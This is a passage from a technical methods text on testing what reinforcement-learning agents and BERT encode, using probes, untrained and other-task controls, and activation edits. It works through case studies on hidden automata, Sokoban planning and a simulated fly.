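The researchers also trained a large nonlinear decoder to draw a floor plan from the final hidden state, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the path. They scored each plan by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area that either covers. The average was 32.5% for trained memories and 12.5% for untrained ones on the same paths. The decoder had also learned what houses look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. So a good memory of the path might be enough to produce much of the map, and a decoder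 given the visited positions directly would show how much.

These comparisons fill only the column of the two-by-two design that uses the trained agent's paths. The Bug agents served only to put the learned agents' performance in context. Replaying Bug's paths through both networks would test whether the trained network still builds a better map when another agent chooses the route.

For agents with a depth camera, the untrained memory produced slightly better maps than the trained one by intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), but worse maps by balanced accuracy (53.1% against 61.8%). The paper conjectures that sight allows easier strategies, so training is less likely to produce a map.

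The blind agents' memories also seemed to depend on the goal. Another decoder estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a hidden state from a different episode. It did worse on excursions, which are loops that return the agent to roughly where it had been, and the researchers concluded that the agents forget detours that don't help them reach the goal. They found at least one excursion in 62% of the 216 episodes they labelled by hand.

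Another explanation is geometric. A decoder can reconstruct a direct path fairly well by interpolating between the start and the present position, but it can't reconstruct a loop that way. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could replay scripted loops of the same shape through the trained network, with the goal placed so that some loops lead past an obstacle towards it and others lead nowhere. If the network selectively forgets useless detours, the decoder should recover the useful loops more accurately.

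## Separating task-specific from incidental encoding

A positive training gain shows that training made a feature easier to decode, but not that the task needed the feature. Almost any maze task gives an agent a reason to tell walls from floor, and the visual filters that do this may also make a door's colour easier to decode. An agent that learned to find a key could therefore encode the door's colour better than an untrained network does, even if its reward never depended on the door.

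A stronger control is an agent with the same architecture, trained in the same environment on a task that doesn't need the feature. If probes decode the feature equally well from both agents, the gain over the untrained baseline is incidental, a by-product of training in that environment. If they decode it less well from the control, the difference may be task-specific. Such a control would help, for example, with the blind agents' memories, which seemed to depend on the goal.

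### Two tasks and two features

Suppose agents A and B walk down the same corridor, which begins with a red or blue square and ends at a junction. Agent A earns a reward for turning left after red and right after blue. Agent B earns a reward for ringing a bell once in the second half of the corridor, whatever the colour. Feature $a$ is the colour and feature $b$ is whether the agent has passed the midpoint. If $S_A(a)$ is agent A's probe score for feature $a$, and so on, the contrast between the tasks is

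$$C = [S_A(a) - S_B(a)] - [S_A(b) - S_B(b)].$$

The probes might give these accuracies:

| Network | Colour ($a$) | Past the midpoint ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 60% |
| Agent A, colour task | 95% | 82% |
| Agent B, bell task | 80% | 84% |

Agent A, trained on the colour task, gains 25 points from training for colour and 22 for the midpoint. Agent B, trained on the bell task, gains 10 and 24. Agent A's gain is therefore 15 points larger for colour and 2 points smaller for the midpoint, a contrast of 17 points. Only the colour encoding is task-specific, and only in part, because training on the bell task also produces a 10-point gain. Without agent B, the midpoint encoding would have seemed specific to the colour task too.

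Subtracting the difference on feature $b$ removes any general advantage one agent has over the other. If agent A's hidden states were simply less noisy, its probes might score 15 points higher than agent B's on both features, and the contrast would be zero.

A researcher should report all four scores along with the contrast, because a difference on either feature can produce the same contrast. It would also be 17 if the agents tied on colour and agent A scored 17 points lower than agent B on the midpoint. The researcher should also report the untrained network's scores, even though they cancel out of the formula. If the untrained network scored 95% on colour, agent A would have learned nothing about colour and agent B would have lost 15 points.

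A feature that scores near the maximum can also distort the contrast, so the best choice is two features with similar untrained scores, well below 100%. To get an error bar, the researcher can train several pairs of agents, with both agents in a pair starting from the same initial weights, and calculate one contrast per pair.

### Tasks that differ in more than the feature

If agent B's task is too hard, the agent may learn almost nothing, and comparing against it becomes much like comparing against an untrained network. If the task is very easy, the agent may succeed after a few thousand updates, after which training may do little to improve its representation. Both agents should therefore reach a good success rate. The easiest way to build tasks of similar difficulty is to change only the reward rule. For example, the square could vary in both colour and shape, with one agent rewarded for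 turning according to colour and the other according to shape.

The environment must draw colour and shape independently. If red objects are usually circles, the control agent, which needs only the shape, can use colour instead and so has a reason to encode it.

The agents will also behave differently, so their probe scores should come from the same recorded paths. Even then, agent A's upcoming turn still depends on the colour, so the difference in scores could reflect a planned turn rather than a memory of the colour. A sign at the junction showing whether red means left or right in that episode can separate the plan from the memory, because neither colour corresponds to a particular turn until the agent sees the sign.

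Training length is harder to match. An agent trained for five times as many updates may have sharper general features, but giving both agents the same number of updates can leave one far from solving its task. The researcher can save checkpoints and compare the agents twice, once at equal numbers of updates and once at equal success rates. If the contrast appears in only one comparison, it may come from the amount of training.

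### Features that training suppresses

Training can make features harder to decode, as it did for one of the Atari encoders. The standard demonstration of this uses image classifiers. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen generated 100,000 images of objects, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to identify one of these features while the other two varied independently, then fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers.

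Training raised the probe's accuracy on the target feature unless that accuracy was already at its maximum. Accuracy on the other features fell below the untrained network's but stayed above chance. This pattern held in both AlexNet and ResNet-50, and also with images of large letters made of smaller letters. On those images, a probe on an untrained AlexNet identified either the large or the small letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance.

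A task can strongly affect what a network encodes even when training on it doesn't raise a probe's accuracy. For example, a probe for colour might score 90% on an untrained network, 90% after training on colour and 60% after training on shape. Training on colour didn't improve the probe's score, but it prevented the 30-point loss seen after training on shape. To see this, a researcher needs to compare the colour-trained network with both the untrained network and the shape-trained one.

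Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured one feature, and the other was sometimes harder to decode than before training. Probes of an untrained network decoded colour most easily, then shape, then texture, and the trained networks favoured the features in the same order. In a separate experiment, an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

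This matters when choosing agent A's task, because a feature may be enough to earn the reward without being necessary. If brightness also indicates the correct turn, the agent may learn to use brightness and lose its encoding of colour. The researcher would then find no task-specific encoding of colour, even though colour always indicated how to earn the reward.

An agent trained on another task is not simply a better control than an untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen found that trained networks' representations were more similar to an untrained network's than to those of networks trained on a different task. Their networks received a correct label for every image, whereas an agent may receive one reward at the end of an episode, so training may suppress task-irrelevant features less strongly or more slowly in agents.

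Agents that learn without an external reward also discard features. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) sorts features by whether the agent can change them and whether they determine the reward. The difficult case is a feature that matters to the reward but that the agent can neither change nor predict, such as a light that switches between red and green at random. Only the reward distinguishes such a feature from irrelevant noise. Training a network to predict the next observation doesn't teach it to remember the light's current colour, because that colour doesn't help predict the next one.

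*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reaches a related result for skill discovery, which trains an agent to learn distinguishable behaviours. The paper argues that skill-discovery objectives produce representations that ignore features with no effect on anything the agent can control. An agent trained by prediction or skill discovery is therefore a useful comparison but not a neutral one, because it may score below the untrained network on the feature that the agent trained on the task reward needs.

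### The same task with different learning algorithms

The learning algorithm can change the representation even when the task stays the same. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks on a maze modelled on a labyrinth for mice, with six two-way choices on the route to the goal. Both networks received a view of the maze from above, had the same layers up to their outputs, and learned to solve the maze. One learned with DQN, which estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other learned with PPO, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

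The researchers measured how similar each network's activity was for different pairs of states, using cosine similarity. Some pairs shared the same best action. Others had the same role in the maze under an MDP homomorphism, which is a relabelling of states and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged:

$$P(s,a,s') = P(g_s s,\, g_a a,\, g_s s'), \qquad r(s,a) = r(g_s s,\, g_a a).$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, $r$ is the reward, and $g_s$ and $g_a$ relabel the states and actions. In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the top left and bottom right cells have the same role. Both are one step from the goal, but the agent must move right from the top left cell and up from the bottom right cell.

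After training, DQN's activity was similar for states with the same role, while PPO's was similar for states with the same best action. This fits what each algorithm has to estimate, because states with the same role have the same expected future reward.

The two groupings overlap too little to explain the result for PPO, since only 5% of the pairs with the same best action also had the same role. However, 62% of the pairs with the same role also had the same best action, which could explain why DQN's activity was also slightly more similar for states with the same best action.

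DQN and PPO also collect data differently, since DQN reuses old experience and PPO learns from its current behaviour. Halvagal and colleagues therefore tested SARSA(n), which estimates future reward like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. On a smaller maze, it grouped states as DQN did, so the learning objective is a better explanation than data collection.

A control trained on another task should use the same algorithm as the agent under study, because otherwise differences between the two may reflect the algorithm rather than the task. The stage of training also matters. In both networks, similarity first rose across all pairs of states and later stayed high mainly for the pairs that each algorithm favoured. This characteristic pattern appeared before performance peaked, so an agent stopped early could differ from one trained to the end, even on the same task.

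The main maze comparison used one network per algorithm, and PPO trained for 4 million steps while DQN trained for at most 2 million (10,000 episodes of up to 200 steps). The pattern was weaker in the video game Pong, where the researchers could only compare states with their mirror images. Cosine similarity also differs from a probe score, because two states can have very similar activity overall and still differ along one direction that a linear probe can read.

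### A supervised ceiling for hidden automata

When an agent scores low on a feature that its task requires, the network may have been unable to represent the feature, or training may have failed to teach it. Allchin separated these possibilities by training the same kind of network directly on the correct answers. Each task was a hidden automaton whose true state Allchin knew at every step.

In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment draws it at random on the others. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain. It earns a reward only at the end, if the number of 1s is even.

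Because the automaton is known, the best possible success rate can be calculated backwards from the last step:

$$V(q,r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1).$$

Here $q$ is the hidden state, $r$ is the number of steps left, $\delta(q,a)$ is the state after symbol $a$, and $p$ is the chance that the agent controls a step. $V(q,0)$ is 1 if the final state earns the reward and 0 otherwise. On parity, an agent that controls the last step can make the number of 1s even, and an agent that doesn't control it succeeds half the time. With $p = 0.5$, the best success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the best rate.

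The study combined four measurements:

| Measurement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Success compared with the best possible and with random play | Whether the agent learned to control the automaton |
| Probe on the agent's own episodes | Whether the state is readable where the agent usually goes |
| Probe on random play | Whether the agent's habits made the state easier to guess |
| Same network trained on the true states | Whether the architecture can hold the state |

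With supervised training, a GRU network predicted the hidden state with 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A low score after reinforcement learning therefore meant that the agent had failed to learn the state, not that the network was too small. The supervised score provides a ceiling to use alongside the untrained control, but it doesn't show that an agent could find the same solution from rewards alone.

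Allchin then trained agents with two optimisers, A2C and the stronger PPO. Each used two ways of crediting a final reward to earlier actions: giving every step full credit, or giving earlier steps less. The probe gap in this table is accuracy minus the majority floor, averaged over five seeds:

| Optimiser and credit | Parity: success relative to best | Parity: probe gap | Divisibility by 3: success relative to best | Divisibility by 3: probe gap |
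|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, reduced credit | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, reduced credit | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

In the second task, the symbols form a binary number and the agent earns a reward if the number is divisible by 3. The supervised ceilings were about +0.46 for parity and +0.60 for divisibility by 3, so even PPO's agents learned only part of the hidden state. On parity, A2C's agents did no better than random play, and probes recovered almost nothing from their hidden states.

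When A2C was trained five times as long with full credit for every step, its success on divisibility by 3 rose to 0.95 and its probe gap to +0.34, but its performance on parity stayed at the level of random play. Matching agents only by training length is therefore a problem, because the same number of updates can produce very different amounts of learning on two tasks.

Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. A 1 swaps even and odd, and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so the agent has to account for every earlier symbol. By contrast, the state of an automaton that tracks only the last symbol doesn't depend on any symbol before it.

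To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton failed the probe if the agents' average recovery was below 0.5, halfway between the majority floor and a perfect score. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed (83%), compared with 20 of the other 50 (40%).

Of the 106 failures, 103 remained with a nonlinear probe. On random play, 102 remained and ten more automata failed, because the agents' own behaviour had made the states of those ten easier to guess. The pattern also held for any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7. However, the percentages depend on the mix of automata. The permutation automata that Allchin expected to be hardest make up only about 1% of suitable automata drawn at random, so the study oversampled them.

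The paper proposes that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about actions before it. If the agent's later actions don't respond to what happens in between, the average learning signal for an action with $s$ steps still to come is at most a constant times

$$\big(c + (1-c)\sigma\big)^s,$$

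where $c$ is the share of steps the agent controls and $\sigma$ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks differences between states. For parity, $\sigma$ is 0 and $c$ is 0.5, so the limit halves with every step and is about 0.001 of its original size after ten. An agent that does respond to later symbols can escape this limit, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

The study did not probe an untrained GRU, which is its main omission. This probably matters little for parity over long sequences, which can rarely be decoded from random networks. But it could matter a great deal for tasks that depend on the last few symbols, since an untrained network may already retain those. For example, the agents that had to reach a required ending had a probe gap of +0.62, some of which could be incidental. The states of many automata that forget old symbols also depend on recent ones, so incidental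 encoding might explain part of the difference between 83% and 40%.

These automata would also suit the contrast between tasks. Many use the same two symbols, so a researcher could run the same random strings through two agents, one trained on parity and one on divisibility by 3, and probe each agent for both tasks' hidden states. The existing results come from a single-author preprint and still need independent replication.

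Allchin compared networks before and after reinforcement learning in a small extension of the work to the language model Qwen2.5. On one counting task with eight steps, a probe scored 0.87 before reinforcement learning, against a chance level of 0.14. A high score after training would therefore have shown very little by itself about what the training added.

### An odour-seeking control in a simulated fly

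Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, compared agents trained on the objective of interest with untrained networks and an agent trained on another task. They wanted to explain a signal in the fruit fly's brain that predicts whether the fly will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Their agents controlled a simulated fly by choosing one of seven movements every tenth of a second.

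Twenty simulated flies learned from different forms of intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity, without external reward. The researchers placed each fly on a rotating ball, switched off its vision and smell, and recorded nine 30-minute runs. A linear probe predicted the direction of each turn from the network's activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier.

The best agent used DIAYN, a method that assigns the agent a numbered skill and rewards it for making different skills distinguishable. These are the probes' balanced accuracies for the DIAYN agent, its untrained control and an agent trained with CSF, another skill-learning method:

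| Network | Hidden state before the turn | Raw body sensors before the turn | Hidden state during the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.985 |
| DIAYN with random weights | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.812 |
| CSF | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.921 |

DIAYN's apparent gain from training before the turn is 0.282. But the untrained network chose its own movements, so this gain reflects differences in both weights and behaviour. DIAYN's raw body sensors alone scored 0.791, which suggests that a random network replaying DIAYN's runs might score much higher than the 0.539 the untrained network scored on its own runs.

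CSF is a useful control because it had the same architecture, environment and training length, and also kept one skill throughout each run. Taking the direction of a future turn as feature $a$ and the direction of a turn in progress as feature $b$, the contrast is

$$(0.821 - 0.527) - (0.985 - 0.921) = 0.230.$$

Most of the difference between DIAYN and CSF seems to come from how the agents move, rather than from DIAYN teaching its agent to encode future turns. Before the turn, the two agents' probe scores differ by 0.294 when the probe uses hidden states and by 0.291 when it uses raw sensors. The hidden state improves on the sensors by only 0.030 for DIAYN and 0.027 for CSF.

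A likely reason is that each DIAYN run used one skill, and many skills turned mostly in one direction. If an agent makes ten left turns for every right turn, recognising the run is enough to predict 91% of its turns. The researchers split individual turns, not whole runs, between training and test sets, so the probe could learn to recognise runs. DIAYN's network also received the skill as an input.

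The agent trained on another task had the same architecture but learned to seek the source of an odour. On the ball, it turned right 10,541 times and never turned left, so there was no way to score a probe for direction. Nine of the twenty intrinsically motivated agents also turned in only one direction or not at all. A missing score doesn't mean that the probe performed at chance, so it can't show that the odour-seeking network lacked the information.

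Even a valid score would have been hard to interpret, because the odour-seeking agent trained for 10 million decisions instead of 50 million, in an arena with fewer obstacles and one odour source instead of three. It had already mastered its task, so more training alone might not have made it turn left.

The researchers could fix the comparison by replaying DIAYN's recorded inputs through the odour-seeking, CSF and random networks, then testing each probe on whole runs left out of its training data. Each intrinsic method also needs more than one training run, because the published error of 0.009 for DIAYN measures variation between splits of the same agent's turns, not between agents trained with different seeds.

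## Testing whether the agent uses what a probe finds

An agent may encode a feature more strongly than both an untrained network and an agent trained on another task, and still not act on it. For example, the agent may have used the colour of the square in an early strategy, then switched to a strategy that doesn't use the colour while still encoding it in the hidden state.

An agent may use what a probe finds even when the training gain is zero, since training may have changed only the layer that picks actions. Malegaonkar and colleagues saw something similar when an exploration bonus greatly raised success but barely changed what a probe could decode. Probing on random play, as Allchin did with hidden automata, doesn't test whether the agent uses what the probe finds, because it changes the agent's inputs without directly editing its hidden state.

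To test use, a researcher has to change the feature inside the hidden state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### Adding a probe's direction

Suppose a linear probe scores the corridor agent's hidden state $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$, which is positive for red and negative for blue.

1. Run episodes with a blue cue up to a chosen step.
2. Replace the hidden state with $h' = h + \alpha\, w / \lVert w \rVert$.
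3. Let the agent continue from the edited state and choose its own actions.
4. Count how often it turns left, the correct turn after red, and compare this with the same episodes without the edit.
5. Repeat in the opposite direction, from red to blue.
6. Repeat everything with control vectors in place of $w$.

The edit changes the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, so setting $\alpha = -2(w \cdot h + b)/\lVert w \rVert$ flips the score's sign and keeps its size. If the agent uses the colour, it should turn the wrong way, and its success rate should fall from nearly 100% towards 0%. If the edit only damages the hidden state, the agent should be left guessing, with a success rate of about 50%. Step 5 matters because a damaged agent might always turn left, which would look like a successful edit from blue to red.

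What an edit tests also depends on when the researcher makes it. An edit just after the square disappears tests whether the agent's memory carries the change down the corridor, while an edit at the junction tests only whether the agent acts on the change. If the agent can still see evidence of the colour, its next observation may undo the edit, so the researcher may have to repeat the edit at every step.

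### Removing a feature

Another approach is to delete the feature and see whether the agent does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. For a feature with two values, the edit removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Once its direction is removed, the old probe gives every state the same score, but a new probe may find the feature along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly fitting a new probe and removing its direction until a probe scored within one percentage point of the majority floor.

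"Amnesic Probing" compares removing the directions that encode a feature with removing the same number of random directions. A second control supplies the correct labels as extra inputs after the removal and retrains the later layers. If performance recovers, losing the feature is enough to explain the damage. The paper calls this control selectivity, but it is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

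These results are for BERT's last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was 94%.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (majority floor) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
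| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Probe accuracy did not correlate detectably with the damage from removing a feature, although with six features only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

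The fall from 94% to 7% makes the result for grammatical dependency look much more convincing than it is. BERT's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three features, and removing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of them.

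They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average state and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the feature. With 41 directions removed for grammatical dependency, word accuracy was 79% after mean projection and 87% after LEACE, compared with 94% after random removal. BERT therefore seems to use this information, but the loss is 7 to 15 points rather than 87.

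Removal can also produce states that correspond to no real input. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's encoding of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They used separate "validation" probes to measure completeness, which is how fully the edit changed the target feature, from 0 to 1. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33, while a method that used the same kind of classifiers to swap singular and plural scored 1.00 and affected an unrelated feature only slightly more.

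They explain that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, whereas swapping "boy" for "boys" gives an ordinary sentence. The validation probes had never been given a state without number, so the low score may partly reflect the probes' errors. The corridor agent has never had an episode without a colour either, so swapping red and blue is a better test than removing the colour.

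### Controls for an edit

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Whether any push of this size changes behaviour |
| Removal of equally many random dimensions | Whether losing this much of the hidden state does the damage |
| An unrelated feature's direction | Whether any meaningful change to the hidden state does the same |
| The same edit in an untrained network | How large an effect can arise without learning |

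Random directions are a fairly weak control because the hidden state barely varies along most of them, and later layers may be insensitive to changes there. The direction for an unrelated feature, such as the shape of the square, is a stronger control. The two edits should be the same size relative to the normal variation of the feature each one changes. If the test removes the colour information instead of editing it, the control should remove the same amount of variance as well as the same number of dimensions.

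An untrained network needs its own probe, because its directions don't correspond to the trained agent's. Its turns have no learned relation to the colour, so an edit from blue to red will make left turns more likely in some random networks and less likely in others. The spread of these effects shows how large an accidental effect can be. If the edit works reliably in the trained agent but the training gain is zero, the agent has probably learned to use a trace of the colour that its architecture keeps even without training.

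### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can produce the predicted behaviour through a mechanism that the agent never normally uses. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state, $x$, is +1 after red and −1 after blue, and affects the policy only through a unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 3)$ and makes a left turn more likely. That unit is always off in real episodes. Adding 2 to $x$ after a blue cue gives +1, the normal value for red, and the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Adding 6 gives 5, which switches the unit on and makes the agent turn left, as predicted.

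The random control would not detect this. In a hidden state of 200 numbers, a random vector of length 6 typically changes $x$ by only about 0.4, so the unit stays off. The researcher would see a large effect from the probe's direction and none from random directions, and wrongly conclude that the agent uses $x$.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common intervention methods push activity outside its natural distribution. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also activate hidden pathways like the one above. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which edits succeed for the right reason, so it is hard to validate any test that tries to separate them from those that succeed for the wrong reason.

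One precaution is to try a range of strengths and check whether the effect appears while $x$ is still within its normal range. Another is activation patching, which copies activity recorded on one input into a run on another. A whole hidden state copied from a red episode, at the same place in the corridor, is one the agent can have. Copying a single coordinate is riskier, because its value may be normal on its own but never occur with the values of the other coordinates.

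### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* combines probes, an observation baseline, training checkpoints and edits. The agent plays Sokoban, where it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no explicit model of the game and learned from reward over 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Its recurrent network has three layers, updates them three times per step, and keeps 32 numbers for each square in each layer.

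The researchers suspected that the agent planned square by square, so they probed for two features of each square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never, and the rest of the episode supplied the label. The table gives the macro F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the five classes, with the range across layers for the hidden state:

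| Probe input | Agent's next step | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation of the 3×3 patch around it | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Hidden state at the square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Hidden state of the 3×3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The single-square baseline is weak because what happens on a square later depends on the rest of the board, and the hidden state can contain information about the whole board. Since the whole board is visible to the agent, the higher scores may show only that the network has made the agent's future behavior easier to decode.

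The decoded arrows often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, these routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When the researchers blocked a route with a wall, the routes often changed. The probes' predictions became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving. Probes that predicted the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead only slightly beat their baseline, so the researchers rejected the idea that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves.

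They also probed checkpoints from every million steps over the first 50 million. Probe scores improved mostly early in training, and checkpoints with higher scores tended to solve more additional levels when given five steps to "think". This is only suggestive, since many abilities improve together early in training. The first checkpoint had already trained for a million steps, so the comparison doesn't include an untrained network. Including one would be valuable, because even random convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring squares and might beat the single-square baseline.

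The edits are the best evidence that the agent uses these features. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, it took the shorter option. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a directional vector at the start of the long one, repeating the edits as the episode continued. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level the long way. The control used vectors of similar length from randomly initialised probes:

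| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, presumably because disturbing the short route leaves the long one as the obvious alternative. The 56.2% in the first layer was only 25 points above the result for random vectors, so it would look much more impressive without that comparison. Results also varied widely among the five random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so using more probes would have given a better estimate. Edits that were too weak or too strong did worse, and the researchers suggest that the strong ones pushed activity outside its normal range.

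Walls always have the label "never", so the vector for "never" may partly represent a wall. The agent might then take the long route because the edit makes it treat the short one as blocked, not because the edit changes a plan. Consistent with this, leaving out the "never" vectors made the edits less successful, especially for the agent's own path. A direction from a probe for walls would be a useful control.

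A further experiment avoided this problem by using only directional vectors. In 200 other levels, the agent pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor that it needed to enter later, and it failed every time. It solved most of these levels when given a few steps to think first. Adding vectors for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels without the extra time. An edit that merely delayed the first push might also help, so this experiment also needs random vectors as a comparison.

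Even within one agent, a higher probe score did not guarantee a more effective edit. The single-square probe for box pushes scored highest in the second layer, but the vector for pushing the box aside did no better there than random vectors. The vector for stepping into the corridor worked well in the same layer.

### A partner's intended corridor

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post by one researcher, tried a similar method on two cooperating agents. The agents moved through a 9×7 grid towards goals at the ends of three corridors and were penalized for colliding. Each agent knew its own goal but had to infer its partner's goal from the partner's movements.

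A linear probe on one agent's hidden state predicted the partner's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 (about chance) at the start of the episode and 0.903 by the fifth step. The researcher then added the probe's vector for a different corridor to the hidden state. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. Of the three probe vectors, only the one for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. If the probe vectors were no more effective than the random one, at least one of the three would beat it by chance 75% of the time.

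The post suggests that the probe found a direction the policy does not use, but there are simpler possible explanations. By the fifth step, the partner's position may already reveal its corridor, and the post reports no probe on that position. The agent also sees its partner again on the next step, which could correct the edited belief, whereas the Sokoban study repeated its edits. Finally, the agent has its own goal, so a different belief about its partner might only make it wait briefly when both approach the same corridor, and an average over all steps could easily miss that wait.

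The two agents also shared one set of weights. The researcher acknowledges that the decoded intent may be an artefact of this, since a network that computes its own route might compute its partner's in the same way. The post is informal work on a small environment, and its evidence that the partner's corridor was decodable is much stronger than its evidence that the agent ignored it.

### Interpreting a failed edit

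An edit may fail because the agent doesn't use the feature or because the researcher changed the wrong direction. Suppose one hidden unit holds $c + n$ and another holds $n$, where $c$ is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and $n$ is unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.25. The best linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first and recovers $c$ perfectly. If the policy instead adds the two units, it gets $c + 2n$, and turning according to the sign of that sum is right 98% of the time.

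Adding the probe's direction raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the policy's sum doesn't change and the edit fails, even though the agent depends on the colour. Adding the difference between the average red and blue states would work, because it changes only the first unit. Researchers can also choose directions by how well the edits work, as *Pretty Linear Liars* did, but this makes them more likely to find a dormant pathway. They should test the chosen direction on new episodes and at normal strengths.

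A linear edit may also fail because the network encodes the feature nonlinearly. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits were more reliable than linear ones in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, so a failed linear edit in the middle of a network is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the feature.

Redundant storage can also hide an agent's use of information. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover most of the information, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower. An agent might similarly keep the colour in two layers of its memory and restore an edited copy from the other. Researchers could check whether an edit lasted by fitting probes to later layers and later steps of unedited episodes, then applying them to the edited ones.

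Copying the entire hidden state from a red episode into a blue one helps separate these explanations. If the agent still turns right, it probably relies on something outside that state, such as its current view. If it turns left, the state matters, and the researcher can copy smaller parts of it to find out which ones matter. If copying the whole state makes the agent turn left but lasting edits to the colour don't, the agent may rely on something that normally accompanies the colour, such as a turn it has already chosen.

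A null result also needs a positive control, such as an edit to the planned turn at the junction. If that edit has no effect either, the method is probably at fault. If the positive control works and the colour edit changes none of 300 turns, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, but this bound applies only to that edit at that step.
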